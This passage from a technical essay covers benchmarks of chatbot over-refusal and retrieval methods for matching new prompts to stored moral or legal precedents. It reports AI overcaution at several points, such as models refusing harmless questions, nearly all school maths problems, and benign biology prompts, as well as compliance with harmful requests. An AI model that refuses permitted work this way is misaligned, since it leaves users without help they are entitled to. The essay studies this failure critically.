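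Across all 450 prompts, Llama 2 with its original system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer) handled 67 per cent correctly and Mistral 71 per cent. Despite these similar totals, Llama 2 refused most of the harmless questions, while Mistral answered most of the harmful ones.

Refusing a harmless request and helping with a harmful one are not the same as false matches and missed matches. A model that confuses the two texts in a minimal pair could make either mistake, and either would resemble a false match. XSTest contains no distant pairs, so it provides no evidence about missed matches.

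Later work confirms that a good score on harmless prompts doesn't guarantee one on harmful prompts. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a model trained to refuse in a psychologically informed way. After the training, it refused only 3.6 per cent of XSTest's safe prompts, but its refusal rate on the unsafe contrasts had fallen from 59 to 17 per cent. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. With so few models, a true correlation of about 0.4 in either direction could still produce that result, so their claim that refusal rates provide essentially no information about harmful compliance is too strong. Still, some individual models clearly differ. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.3 per cent of harmless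 prompts but complied with 30 per cent of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1 per cent on both.

That benchmark was *OR-Bench* (2024), a much larger successor to XSTest with 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories such as violence and privacy. Its developers generated 2,000 harmful prompts in each category, rewrote each into five milder ones, and kept the rewrites that passed an automatic safety check. A separate set contains 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused. Rewriting makes such a large collection practical, but a rewrite can differ from its original in more than one detail, so the two aren't strictly a minimal pair.

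*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduces XSB, which is closer to XSTest in size and design. It has 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts in 12 types, and it marks the words in each prompt that might cause a refusal. Another version has multi-turn conversations.

The older collections now do little to distinguish leading models. For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent prompts from ten public collections, including XSTest, to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. The models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The classic collections of harmless prompts were close to saturated, leaving the models little room to improve. XSTest has been public since 2023, so developers may have trained on it or on similar prompts. Röttger and his co-authors had warned that failing their test reveals a weakness but that passing it doesn't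 establish a general strength.

Refusals in specialised fields can be much more common. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 per cent of the time on 12 biology prompts rated benign, with five attempts at each. The topic itself may be the reason for these refusals, rather than a mistake in matching, because a developer worried about biological weapons might choose to have the model refuse nearly everything on the subject.

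Most XSTest pairs also test whether a model understands a word or a context, not whether it can weigh reasons. Once a model knows what a Python process is, for example, no moral question remains. The pairs in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) are more like N and the fraud with the new account number. The prompts in each pair concern the same event or institution but differ in what the user wants. The harmless prompt asks for a factual explanation, and the harmful one asks for advocacy or persuasion. Adding such pairs to a model's training data sharply reduced false refusals.

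### What a refusal can show about matching

When a chatbot refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, it treats the prompt like a request that is similar only in wording. This is a false match in behaviour, but it doesn't prove a false match in retrieval, because an ordinary chatbot has no store of cases to retrieve from.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) found evidence that training can produce a similar effect. They trained small models to refuse harmful requests, then had GPT-4o rewrite those requests as harmless ones with the same setting. For example, breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became opening the cabinet and retrieving them legally. One model refused about 4 per cent of these rewrites before the training and 71 per cent afterwards, even though the training also included ordinary requests with helpful answers. When GPT-4o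 reworded the rewrites to make them less similar to the training text, refusals fell to 45 per cent for the least similar version.

Xue and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations by cosine similarity, much as an embedding search would. For each harmless prompt in a separate collection, they found the five to 20 most similar rewrites. On average, the prompts a model refused were closer to their nearest rewrites than the prompts it answered were to theirs.

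But similarity can't explain all the refusals. In another test, a model whose training included about 22,000 ordinary requests still refused 96 per cent of school mathematics problems, which have little in common with burglary. That looks more like a habit of refusing than a false match. When the researchers replaced the ordinary requests with 248 harmless rewrites, refusals of mathematics problems fell to 1 per cent, and refusals on OR-Bench's hard set fell from nearly 100 to 59 per cent. The original model had refused only 17 per cent of that set, so the training still increased false refusals. Compliance with harmful requests also rose on one benchmark, from 1.4 to 8 per cent. Even so, a few hundred near-copies with the opposite answer prevented far more false refusals than thousands of unrelated examples, which is a good reason to include minimal pairs in a store of cases.

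Removing Llama 2's system prompt halved its refusals of safe prompts with no change in its training, so a mistaken refusal may come from the instructions rather than a stored case. To show that a stored case caused a refusal, a tester would have to keep the instructions fixed, check which cases the system retrieved, and remove the suspected false match. If the verdict changes without that case, the match was probably responsible.

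### Moral scenarios with one detail changed

Some collections contain moral judgements instead of refusals. The largest one here, from *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023), starts with 115,000 everyday actions, each with a default judgement from crowd workers. It adds 578,000 short contexts that make an action more or less acceptable, each with a rationale for why it matters. Human evaluators rated 85.9 per cent of the contexts they checked as valid. If that rate holds for the whole collection, about 80,000 contexts are faulty. Many of the valid ones strengthen or weaken a judgement without reversing it, so a tester would have to filter those out first.

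*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) has a much smaller set of 73 pairs from 16 areas of ethics. The two members of each pair differ in a single word, a phrase or the context. One pair contrasts lying to save innocent lives with lying to save one's public face. The set also has 32 pairs of ordinary factual statements, which help distinguish a response to moral content from a response to any change in the text.

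A model may barely react to a small change in wording that matters a great deal to people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes 30 scenarios that researchers reworded slightly to change their meaning. In one, cutting off a local elder's beard "to shame him" becomes cutting it off "to shave him". In another, somebody always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People gave this an average moral rating of 2.56, but the average fell to −0.32 when the person paid off debts before buying food for their children. A GPT model's rating went from 3.70 to 3.81. This is a single example from an old model, but this kind of error would matter in a search for precedents, because nothing in the phrase "food for their children" sounds like wrongdoing.

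A full test also needs pairs in which the changed detail doesn't matter. Otherwise, a method could pass every minimal pair by treating any small edit as decisive. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to make such pairs. The researchers told a language model to change one irrelevant detail of a dilemma, such as the weather or the time of day, but not anyone's relationships or intentions. A good matching method should accept the edited dilemma as a precedent for the original.

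None of these collections directly measures whether a model can find the right moral case in a store. They measure its verdicts, ratings or answers. A direct benchmark would need prompts, a store, and a record of which stored cases people accept as precedents for each prompt. With 100 prompts and 1,000 cases, a complete record would take 100,000 judgements. People could judge only the cases that at least one search method returns, but then a precedent that every method misses would not be counted as a miss. Distant pairs avoid this problem because whoever writes a pair knows beforehand which case the search should find.

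The rationales in the 2023 collection could help someone write distant pairs. Two contexts might excuse quite different actions because each prevents serious harm to someone who can't protect himself. But a rationale like "it could hurt someone" also fits thousands of actions that share no decisive reason, so people would have to check each pair.

### Long rules compared with short rules and cases

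Some studies give a model cases or retrieved texts and measure how its answers change. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared long safety rules with short rules plus example cases. They gave three models 313 harmful requests under three conditions, and when rules were present, they asked for an analysis before the answer. The table shows how often the models complied with undisguised requests.

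| Model | No added rules | Long rules | Short rules with cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.64% | 2.56% | 0.32% |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1.28% | 0.64% | 0.00% |
| Deepthought-8B | 6.22% | 1.61% | 0.32% |

Short rules with cases did best for all three models, but the percentages represent small numbers of requests. For LLaMA-3-8B, the three figures correspond to two, eight and one of the 313 requests. Deepthought improved most clearly, and most of that improvement also occurred with long rules.

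The long rules made all three models less helpful on XSTest's safe prompts. Jin and colleagues suggest that the rules drew attention to alarming words, such as "eliminate" in a question about eliminating jobs at a company.

They then trained two of the models on reasoning that the models had produced with the short rules and cases. Before training, LLaMA-3-8B answered 88.0 per cent of XSTest's 250 safe prompts and Deepthought answered 88.8 per cent. Training them to imitate the reasoning lowered these figures to 85.2 and 86.6 per cent. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for refusing harmful requests with some reasoning, raised them to 89.1 and 91.2 per cent, or about three and six more answers than before training. After reinforcement learning, both models complied with only about 0.2 per cent of the harmful requests. Harmful compliance fell without more false refusals, which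 is encouraging, but the study doesn't report results on XSTest's 200 unsafe contrasts.

Jin and colleagues' experiment doesn't test whether a system can find the right precedent, because they describe no search by similarity and don't print the cases. Their prompt template has a slot for cases related to the request's hazard category, such as violent crime or privacy, when somebody has supplied that category. Selecting cases by category also means matching them by topic. If N and A both fell under fraud, A would be eligible as an example for N, but B would probably be missing because drunk driving belongs to another category.

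Even the benefit of the cases is uncertain. The condition with cases also had shorter rules, and no condition had short rules alone, so the improvement over long rules might come from the cases, the shorter text, or both.

### Harmful text in the retrieval window

In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested what happens when a model receives harmful passages along with a harmless question. Their benchmark, RAGREFUSE, has 2,970 combinations of a question and three, five or seven passages, in areas such as medicine, chemistry and finance. The researchers retrieved the passages by similarity search and controlled the order of the passages and how many were harmful. For example, a question about how doctors evaluate chest pain comes with two ordinary medical passages and one about a fake medical certificate for euthanasia.

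Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4 per cent of the harmless questions in the 495 combinations set aside for testing, and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7 per cent. Llama rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, and it refused more often as the number of harmful passages increased. The difference between the models suggests that the problem depends heavily on training, but two small models can't show how current systems behave. The prompt also limited the models to the information in the passages. When every passage was harmful, a model had little to answer the question with, so some responses counted as refusals may have been reasonable.

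These passages have no verdicts attached, but the finding still matters for a store of cases because many stored cases are harmful requests. The text of a false match such as A could affect a model's answer to N even if the system never counts A's verdict. Developers could test for this by giving a model the same prompt with and without a refused case clearly marked as inapplicable. If the model refuses more often with the case included, the system should remove cases rejected as inapplicable before the model writes its answer.

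### Tidy pairs and disputed verdicts

A common objection to paired tests is that they make the relevant feature too easy to spot. Someone who writes two sentences that differ only in "innocent lives" and "your public face" has already picked out the feature that matters. In real prompts, that feature is mixed in with other facts, and Kilov and colleagues found that some models lost their advantage over lay people when scenarios contained irrelevant details. A method could do well on the pairs and still miss the same feature in a long message.

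Testers can make the pairs less tidy. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes a test that put irrelevant passages in front of moral scenarios. The passages averaged 941 characters, while the scenarios in one collection averaged only 57. A tester could add different irrelevant passages to *x*, *p* and *q* and see whether the method still ranks *p* above *q*. Testers could also take prompts from real users and change one detail in each, so that the surrounding facts weren't written by someone who knew the answer.

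Disagreement about verdicts is harder to deal with. In the example about debts and food, the standard deviation of people's ratings rose from 1.46 to 2.34 when the children were added, so views varied widely around the average of −0.32. A triple requires more agreement than a single rating, because people have to accept the verdicts on *x*, *p* and *q*, and also that the reasons for *p*'s verdict apply to *x*. If 90 per cent of people accept each of these four judgements independently, about 66 per cent accept all four.

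Researchers often remove disputed items. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), for instance, uses only dilemmas where annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions broke the relevant moral rule. This makes the scores easier to interpret, but it excludes many of the prompts where a precedent would be most useful. A tester could instead keep every triple, record how many people accept it, and report results separately for agreed and disputed triples.

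Agreement on a verdict also isn't enough to label *p* and *q*, so annotators would have to say which case they would rely on, and why. People who disagree about posing might label A and B in opposite ways for N, so a method that passed a test based on one person's labels would fail a test based on the other's.

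## Combining the methods in stages

Careful methods of comparing cases are usually too slow to run on every stored case, so most large search systems work in two stages, as MAC/FAC and Case Law Grounding do. A fast but crude method, such as cosine similarity or counting shared words, first picks between ten and a few hundred candidates. A slower, more careful method then processes each candidate together with the prompt, and reorders the candidates or rejects some of them. Engineers call a method that reorders candidates a *reranker*.

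### The recall ceiling

*Recall* is the share of relevant cases that a system finds, so it equals one minus the missed-match rate. In a two-stage system it is a product:

final recall = (share of relevant cases the first stage finds) × (share of those the judge keeps)

The judge can remove false matches from the first stage's results, but it can't recover relevant cases that the first stage missed. If the first stage finds 60 per cent of the relevant cases and the judge keeps 90 per cent of those, the two stages together retrieve 54 per cent. A perfect judge would raise that to 60 per cent. A first stage that found 70 per cent would raise it to 63 per cent, even with the original judge.

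A system doesn't always need every precedent, though. If a prompt has three good ones, and each independently has a 54 per cent chance of surviving, at least one survives about 90 per cent of the time. But misses are seldom independent, because a prompt with an unusual setting probably looks unlike all of its precedents.

The obvious way to raise the ceiling is to pass on more candidates. Ngo, Le and colleagues (2026), in *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026*, measured how much this helps in a competition where systems must find the earlier decisions that a court judgment cited. One of their embedding models gave these results:

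| Candidates passed on | Cited cases among them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 45% |
| 20 | 57% |
| 50 | 71% |
| 100 | 79% |
| 200 | 85% |

A judge that reads ten candidates can recover at most 45 per cent of the cited cases here. Going from 100 to 200 candidates adds only six percentage points, doubles the reading and lets in more false matches. Suppose a query has four relevant cases, and the judge keeps 90 per cent of the relevant candidates and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the others. It would accept about 1.6 relevant cases and 0.4 irrelevant ones from ten candidates, and about three relevant and ten irrelevant ones from 200.

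### Rewriting the prompt by its reasons

Instead of widening the window, a developer can change what the first stage compares. A language model rewrites the new prompt as a short statement of who does what to whom, and why. It does the same once for every stored case, and the system embeds these statements in place of the original texts. The example cases might come out like this:

| Case | Rewritten statement |
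|---|---|
| N (grandmother) | The user deceives someone with impaired judgement to prevent a serious loss to that person, and gains nothing. |
| A (father's house) | The user deceives someone with impaired judgement to cause a serious loss to that person, and gains a house. |
| B (drunk friend) | The user deceives someone with impaired judgement to prevent serious harm to that person, and gains nothing. |

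Before the rewrite, B had almost no words in common with N. Now it shares 16 of the 18 words in N's statement, so it has a good chance of reaching the judge. But A's statement also shares 16 of the 18. The rewrite has made A and N nearly a minimal pair, where "prevent" becomes "cause" and "nothing" becomes "a house", and Frias found that embeddings respond weakly to such changes.

Rewriting recovers the missed match, B, but does not remove the false match, A. This is acceptable in a first stage because the judge can still discard A, and is more likely to do so when it can compare A with B.

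### BRIGHT

The best evidence on rewriting comes from ordinary search. In *BRIGHT*, Su, Yen and colleagues collected 1,385 real questions from the StackExchange forums, programming sites and mathematics competitions, and paired them with texts that help to answer them. Seeing the connection usually takes some reasoning. For example, a competition problem may need a theorem whose statement looks nothing like the problem. For the forum questions, the right passages come from web pages that good answers linked to. Annotators then searched Google for pages on the same topic that don't help, so the collection contains deliberate false matches.

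The usual score is nDCG@10, which covers the first ten results and gives more weight to relevant texts near the top. A relevant text at rank *r* adds 1/log₂(*r* + 1), and the score is the total as a percentage of the highest possible total. If a question has only one relevant text, a system scores 100 for ranking it first, 50 for third, and 0 for eleventh.

The table combines scores from an older copy of Su and colleagues' leaderboard with two scores from *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026). BM25 is the word-matching method that did well on LIMIT.

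| System | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 alone | July 2024 | 14.5 |
| BM25, GPT-4 reranks the top 10 | July 2024 | 17.4 |
| BM25, GPT-4 reranks the top 100 | July 2024 | 17.0 |
| BM25, GPT-4 rewrites the query | July 2024 | 27.0 |
| Best embedding model alone | July 2024 | 22.5 |
| Same model, GPT-4 rewrites the query | July 2024 | 24.8 |
| BM25, GPT-4 rewrites, the reasoning model QwQ reranks | May 2025 | 37.8 |
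| XRR2, top of the older copy | June 2025 | 40.3 |
| NVIDIA's search agent | March 2026 | 50.9 |
| INF-X-Retriever | March 2026 | 63.4 |

GPT-4 raised BM25's score by about three points as a reranker and by more than twelve as a query rewriter, as one would expect if many of the right texts never reached the reranker. Reranking seems to help more once the query is good. Adding QwQ after the rewriting raised the score from 27.0 to 37.8, although QwQ is also a different model from GPT-4. *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking* (2026) found similarly small gains without rewriting, with its best reranker raising BM25's score from 13.7 to 18.9.

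A weak reranker can lower the retrieval score, and can lower it further when it reorders more results. When MiniLM, a small reranker, reordered BM25's top ten, the score fell from 14.5 to 13.1, and when it reordered the top 100, the score fell to 8.3.

GPT-4's rewrites were the model's reasoning about the question, unlike the short statements in the table for N, A and B. This reasoning replaced the question as the search query. Long reasoning supplies words that the right text may contain, which probably explains why a word-matching method gained so much from it.

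The current leader, INF-X-Retriever, does nearly the opposite. It uses a fairly small language model to shorten the question, then runs one embedding search with no reranker. According to *INF-Query-Aligner*, INF trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning to distil the question's core intent into fewer than 200 words. On a version of BRIGHT with longer documents, the embedding model scored 30.5 alone and 54.6 with the rewriting model.

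INF argues against a popular alternative in which a model invents an answer and searches for texts that resemble it. If the model knows the answer, the search is unnecessary, and if it doesn't, the invented answer can lead the search to the wrong texts. This would be a real danger with N, because a model inclined to refuse might invent "I can't help you impersonate someone to a vulnerable relative", and the search would then return refused impersonations.

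INF-X-Retriever's lead doesn't carry over to every kind of search. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tried it on ViDoRe v3, a collection of business documents in six languages, where it scored 51.0. It scored 62.3 when they gave it their own stronger embedding model, but that model scored 64.4 on its own. Rewriting that helps a great deal on one collection can therefore slightly hurt results on another, and nobody has shown which of the two a store of moral cases resembles.

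BRIGHT's labels have problems as well. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, had experts check the texts labeled as correct for the forum questions and found that a fair number were only weakly related to the question. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) had a language model grade the texts against written criteria instead of using BRIGHT's labels, and the order of some rerankers changed. The large gaps in the table are probably real despite these problems, but differences of two or three points may not be.

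### Letting the judge search again

The ceiling applies when the judge can use only the results from the first stage. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues built NVIDIA's agent, which does not have this limit. Its language model receives the question and initial results, and can then write new queries, read the results, and search again before it submits a ranked list with its reasons. With Claude Opus 4.5, the agent raised one embedding model's score on BRIGHT from 38.3 to 50.8. With gpt-oss-120b, a weaker open model, the score rose only to 41.3. On ViDoRe, Opus made about nine searches per question and gpt-oss about two, which may account for some of the difference.

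For N, such an agent might see A and C, notice that both users profit, and search for "deceives someone for their own protection". That query has a reasonable chance of finding B.

This approach is slow and takes a lot of computation. On ViDoRe, an average question took 107 seconds, compared with 0.67 for a plain search, and used about 764,000 input tokens (words or pieces of words). Few people would wait that long for a chatbot to decide whether to help with a text message.

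*Adaptive reranking* is a compromise that needs less computation. When the judge rates a candidate highly, the system adds that candidate's nearest neighbours to the pool, including ones that the original search missed. *Reproducing Adaptive Reranking for Reasoning-Intensive IR* (2026) reports gains of up to 25 per cent on BRIGHT's biology questions. This method would find B if the judge had already accepted something close to B, such as the confused patient on the busy road, but it can't help when every candidate is bad.

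### Reasons in the store, pairs in training

People who judge a case can also record their reasons, and the system can search those reasons as well as the text. B's entry might read "the lie keeps someone safe who can't judge the danger himself". When the system compares N's rewritten statement with this sentence, details such as cars and alcohol don't affect the match.

The ordinary text search is worth keeping alongside it, because the two will miss different cases. If one finds 60 per cent of the relevant cases, the other finds 50 per cent, and their misses are independent, together they find 80 per cent. The misses are probably somewhat correlated, so 80 per cent is optimistic. Using both also gives the judge up to twice as many candidates to read.

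Chinese legal search offers a loose parallel. *How Vital is the Jurisprudential Relevance* (2025) describes a system that uses the articles of law that bear on each case as well as its text. On LeCaRD, a collection of criminal cases, the system improved three measures of ranking by 0.5 to 2.8 per cent. These gains are small, but criminal cases that involve the same article often have similar facts and wording, so the text already contains much of the information the article would add. Recorded reasons should matter more for B and N, which have the same reasons in very different words.

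Another approach is to train the embedding model itself, with distant pairs as partners and minimal pairs as hard negatives. The contrastive loss from the discussion of embeddings shows how strongly such an example would affect the model. Suppose N is the text, B is its partner and A is the only wrong answer. With the invented cosines of 0.41 for B and 0.82 for A, and a temperature of 0.1, the loss is log(1 + e^4.1), or about 4.1. If training swapped the two cosines, the loss would fall to about 0.02.

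Search developers have had some success with this. *ReasonIR* had a language model write, for each document, a difficult question that the document helps to answer and a second text that seems related but doesn't help. The resulting model scored 24.4 on BRIGHT's original questions, 29.9 on rewritten ones, and 36.9 with a reranker. Zhao and colleagues split each question into the points a good answer needs, and wrote negatives that stay on topic but leave out the needed point. Training on these greatly improved a Qwen embedding model, which then outperformed much larger general-purpose models.

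A language model can omit a point more reliably than it can change a moral reason. For example, it can write a passage about dementia that leaves out the treatment, and anyone can check the omission. Whether B is a partner for N, however, is a moral judgement, and a model trained on thousands of such pairs would reproduce the judgement of whoever labelled them. If the labellers thought that posing as someone else was no worse than any other lie, the embedding would apply that view to every future prompt.

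### Searching each verdict separately

Most of the cases close to N may be refusals, because people who mention a relative's dementia, money and a false identity in one message to a chatbot often have bad intentions. An ordinary search would then fill the window with refusals. A system can avoid this by running one search among the cases marked "help" and another among those marked "refuse", and taking the closest few from each.

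In the four-case store, taking one case from each side returns A (refuse) and D, the harmless note about the card number (help). Taking two from each adds C and B. Either way, the judge has examples of both verdicts to compare.

But the split only guarantees variety in the verdicts. In a store of thousands, dozens of approved reminder notes would be closer to N than B is, and B would still miss the window unless the system had also rewritten the texts. The split also makes a simple vote useless, since equal numbers from each side always tie. A weighted vote would still give a result, but it would depend entirely on cosine similarity.

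Even a prompt that deserves a plain refusal would bring back the closest approved cases. For a nerve agent request, these might be questions about how antidotes work, and a lenient judge might accept one. The system therefore has to be able to reject all the cases on one side.

No BRIGHT benchmark result is evidence for or against this method, because web pages don't come with verdicts. Chen and Zhang's data could test it, since their stored comments include verdicts.

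### A missing fact, or no close case

Sometimes no search could settle the matter because the prompt leaves out the decisive fact. N, for example, doesn't state whether the grandmother can still decide for herself. B is a fair comparison if she can't, but if she can, the system should look for cases about deceiving competent adults.

*ClarifyDelphi* (2022) describes an early system for asking about such facts. It worked with Delphi, a model trained on 1.7 million everyday moral judgements, and learned by reinforcement to prefer questions whose possible answers would push Delphi's judgement in opposite directions. It would be highly rewarded for asking "Who will receive the money?" but not for asking "What colour is her phone?" The paper also presents a dataset of more than 30,000 clarifying questions about social and moral situations, and finds that the first two questions generally covered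 the most important missing context.

Current chatbots can ask questions without a separate model, but the criterion still seems right. A system with stored cases can apply it directly. If the closest "help" and "refuse" cases differ in a fact the prompt doesn't mention, the system asks about that fact, adds the answer to the prompt and searches again. HYPO's near misses work on the same principle.

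The weakness of asking a question is that users can lie. Someone who wants to steal from his grandmother will say that the money isn't for him. A question still helps an honest user who forgot to mention something, and it may deter a few dishonest ones.

If no stored case is close enough, the system can fall back on its written rules or a person. It is safer to do this when a judge rejects every candidate than when every candidate falls below a minimum cosine. A minimum of 0.6, for example, would discard B, the good precedent, at 0.41 and keep A, the bad one, at 0.82.

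A developer can't use BRIGHT to measure how well this works. Every question in it has at least one correct text, so a system never gets credit for returning nothing.

### Court decisions as a test

Legal search is closer to moral precedent than web search is, because the stored items are decided cases. COLIEE, the annual competition that Ngo and colleagues entered, uses decisions of the Federal Court of Canada. Organisers remove the citations from a judgment, and systems must find the earlier cases it had cited. According to *UQLegalAI@COLIEE2025* (2025), judgments had about four such cases on average, and a typical decision was about 30,000 tokens long.

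Word matching did well at picking candidates. Ngo and colleagues report that in 2025, BM25 put between 76 and 85 per cent of the cited cases in its first 100 to 200 results. In 2026, their two embedding models found 77 and 79 per cent in the first 100, and 83 and 85 per cent in the first 200. The test cases changed between the two years, but the results show no large advantage for embeddings. Lawyers use fixed phrases for legal tests and procedures, which suits a method that counts words.

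Final results have improved more, with the competition's winning F1 score rising from 0.335 in 2025 to 0.422 in 2026. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* (*precision*) is the share of returned cases that were cited and *R* is recall. The 2026 winner, one of three entries by Ngo and colleagues, had precision and recall of about 42 per cent each.

The winning system drew on a pool of 200 candidates that contained roughly 85 per cent of the cited cases, and its later stages discarded about half of those cases. The search limits recall because later stages cannot recover a case it missed, but on this task the judging lost more cited cases than the search did.

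The winning model for assessing the retrieved cases was a small neural network that used prepared features, including shared words, matching propositions, first-stage rank and area of law. Ngo and colleagues also fine-tuned language models as rerankers, which scored 0.388. They think general-purpose rerankers miss patterns specific to legal cases, which is a point in favour of named factors.

A second COLIEE task asks which paragraph of an earlier case supports a given decision, and it shows the danger of checking candidates too strictly. Ngo and colleagues used BM25 and a reranker to pick paragraphs, then had large language models check them. With one model, 76 per cent of the accepted paragraphs were right, the highest precision of any team, but the system found only 25 per cent of the right paragraphs (its recall). The winning team had 45 per cent precision and 54 per cent recall. Ngo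 and colleagues suspect that the models were too strict and that BM25 had already dropped some paragraphs that used different words.

They also describe an entry that accepted a paragraph only if two models agreed, and report that its recall was 32 per cent, higher than either model achieved alone. Requiring agreement can't raise recall above that of either model, so the entries must have differed in some other way, or the system accepted any paragraph that at least one model approved.

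### Citations and expert labels

COLIEE counts a case as relevant if the judge cited it. These labels are plentiful and come from real decisions, but they are a narrower measure than shared reasons. A judge cites a handful of cases and leaves out others that would have served as well, so COLIEE marks a system wrong for finding an equally good precedent that the judge didn't cite. A judge may also cite a case on a point of procedure that has nothing to do with the facts.

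Some of the methods that help in COLIEE have little to do with reasons either. Ngo and colleagues removed every candidate dated later than the query, which is sensible. They also removed every candidate that appeared elsewhere in the test as a query, because judgments rarely cited those. They used a judgment's length and year, among other features, to predict how many cases to return.

The Chinese collections use expert labels instead. The newer one, LeCaRDv2, has 800 query cases and 55,192 candidates, according to *JUREX-4E* (2025). *LeCaRDv2* (2023) reports that 41 specialists in criminal law labelled the collection in tasks of one query and 30 candidates each. The experts highlighted the passages that influenced them and gave four scores: one each for the characterisation of the offence, the penalty, and the procedure, and one overall. Two cases can therefore score as similar on the offence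 but different on the penalty, a distinction that a citation doesn't record.

These labels have limits too. Agreement on overall relevance was 0.519 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so trained lawyers with written criteria often disagreed about which cases were alike, though the collection's developers take this score as a sign of high quality. If each query had one task of 30 candidates, the experts read 24,000 of about 44 million possible pairs, and a relevant case outside those 30 has no label.

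Scores on LeCaRDv2 are also hard to compare. Some researchers search all 55,000 candidates and others a subset of 1,390, and *GLIER* (2026) has to specify which of the experts' grades count as relevant before calculating scores. COLIEE and LeCaRD come from different legal systems, so comparing their scores wouldn't isolate the effect of the labels.

Expert labels like those in LeCaRDv2 seem to be the better model for a store of moral cases, because a chatbot's past decisions contain no citations and separate scores would let people agree that A and N share a method but differ in purpose.

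### The rewriter's hidden choices

The statements for N, A and B all omit something. Those for N and A don't mention that the user poses as somebody else, which is the feature people disagree about. A different rewriter might have described N as "The user impersonates someone to mislead a relative with dementia about her money." That description is just as accurate, and searching with it would retrieve A but not B.

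The rewriter determines what is relevant before the search begins. This is the circularity objection in a practical form, made worse because nobody downstream can see the mistake. If the judge receives only the rewritten statements, B will appear to match N almost perfectly, and the judge can't take the impersonation into account. *A Short Survey of Viewing Large Language Models in Legal Aspect* (2023) points out that you can't tell from a final answer which stage an error came from.

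Bad rewriting can lower retrieval scores. On BRIGHT, the best early embedding model improved with GPT-4's rewrites, but its score fell from 22.5 to 19.9 when a weaker model, GritLM-7B, did the rewriting.

Developers can limit the harm by giving the judge the original texts and using the rewritten ones only for the search. The system can also write several statements that stress different features, search with each, and pool the results. One statement about impersonation and one about protection would then retrieve both A and B. Developers can then test whether leaving out a particular statement changes the final verdict. These steps don't make the rewriter neutral, but an embedding model also has built-in biases about which similarities count, and nobody can read them.

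### Reading the whole store

A more basic objection is that a small store needs no search. Suppose a stored case takes 50 words, or about 67 tokens. A thousand cases then come to 67,000 tokens, which a current language model can read in one go. Ten thousand come to 670,000, slightly less than NVIDIA's agent used on an average question. If the model reads the whole store, the first stage is unnecessary and can no longer limit the results.

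This works only for short cases, since 33 Canadian court decisions of 30,000 tokens each would fill a window of a million tokens. It also gets expensive if the model has to reread the store for every prompt, although developers can save much of that cost by keeping the processed store in memory.

The larger doubt is whether a model that has read B will use it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect score on the small version of LIMIT doesn't settle this, because the model could look up the answers in the text. Here it would have to notice that a text to a drunk friend bears on a message to a grandmother, with 9,998 other cases in between. That is much closer to what Gick and Holyoak's students failed to do with the fortress story, which they had read minutes earlier.

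A developer could test whether a model needs a retrieval stage by planting pairs of cases that are morally similar but differ on the surface, then asking the model to list the cases it relied on. The test would be repeated with stores of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 cases. If the model keeps finding the planted cases as the store grows, a team with a few thousand short cases can skip retrieval. If it starts to miss them, the model can read the store in batches of 100 and list possible precedents from each. This restores a first stage, but one that compares cases far more carefully than cosine similarity does.
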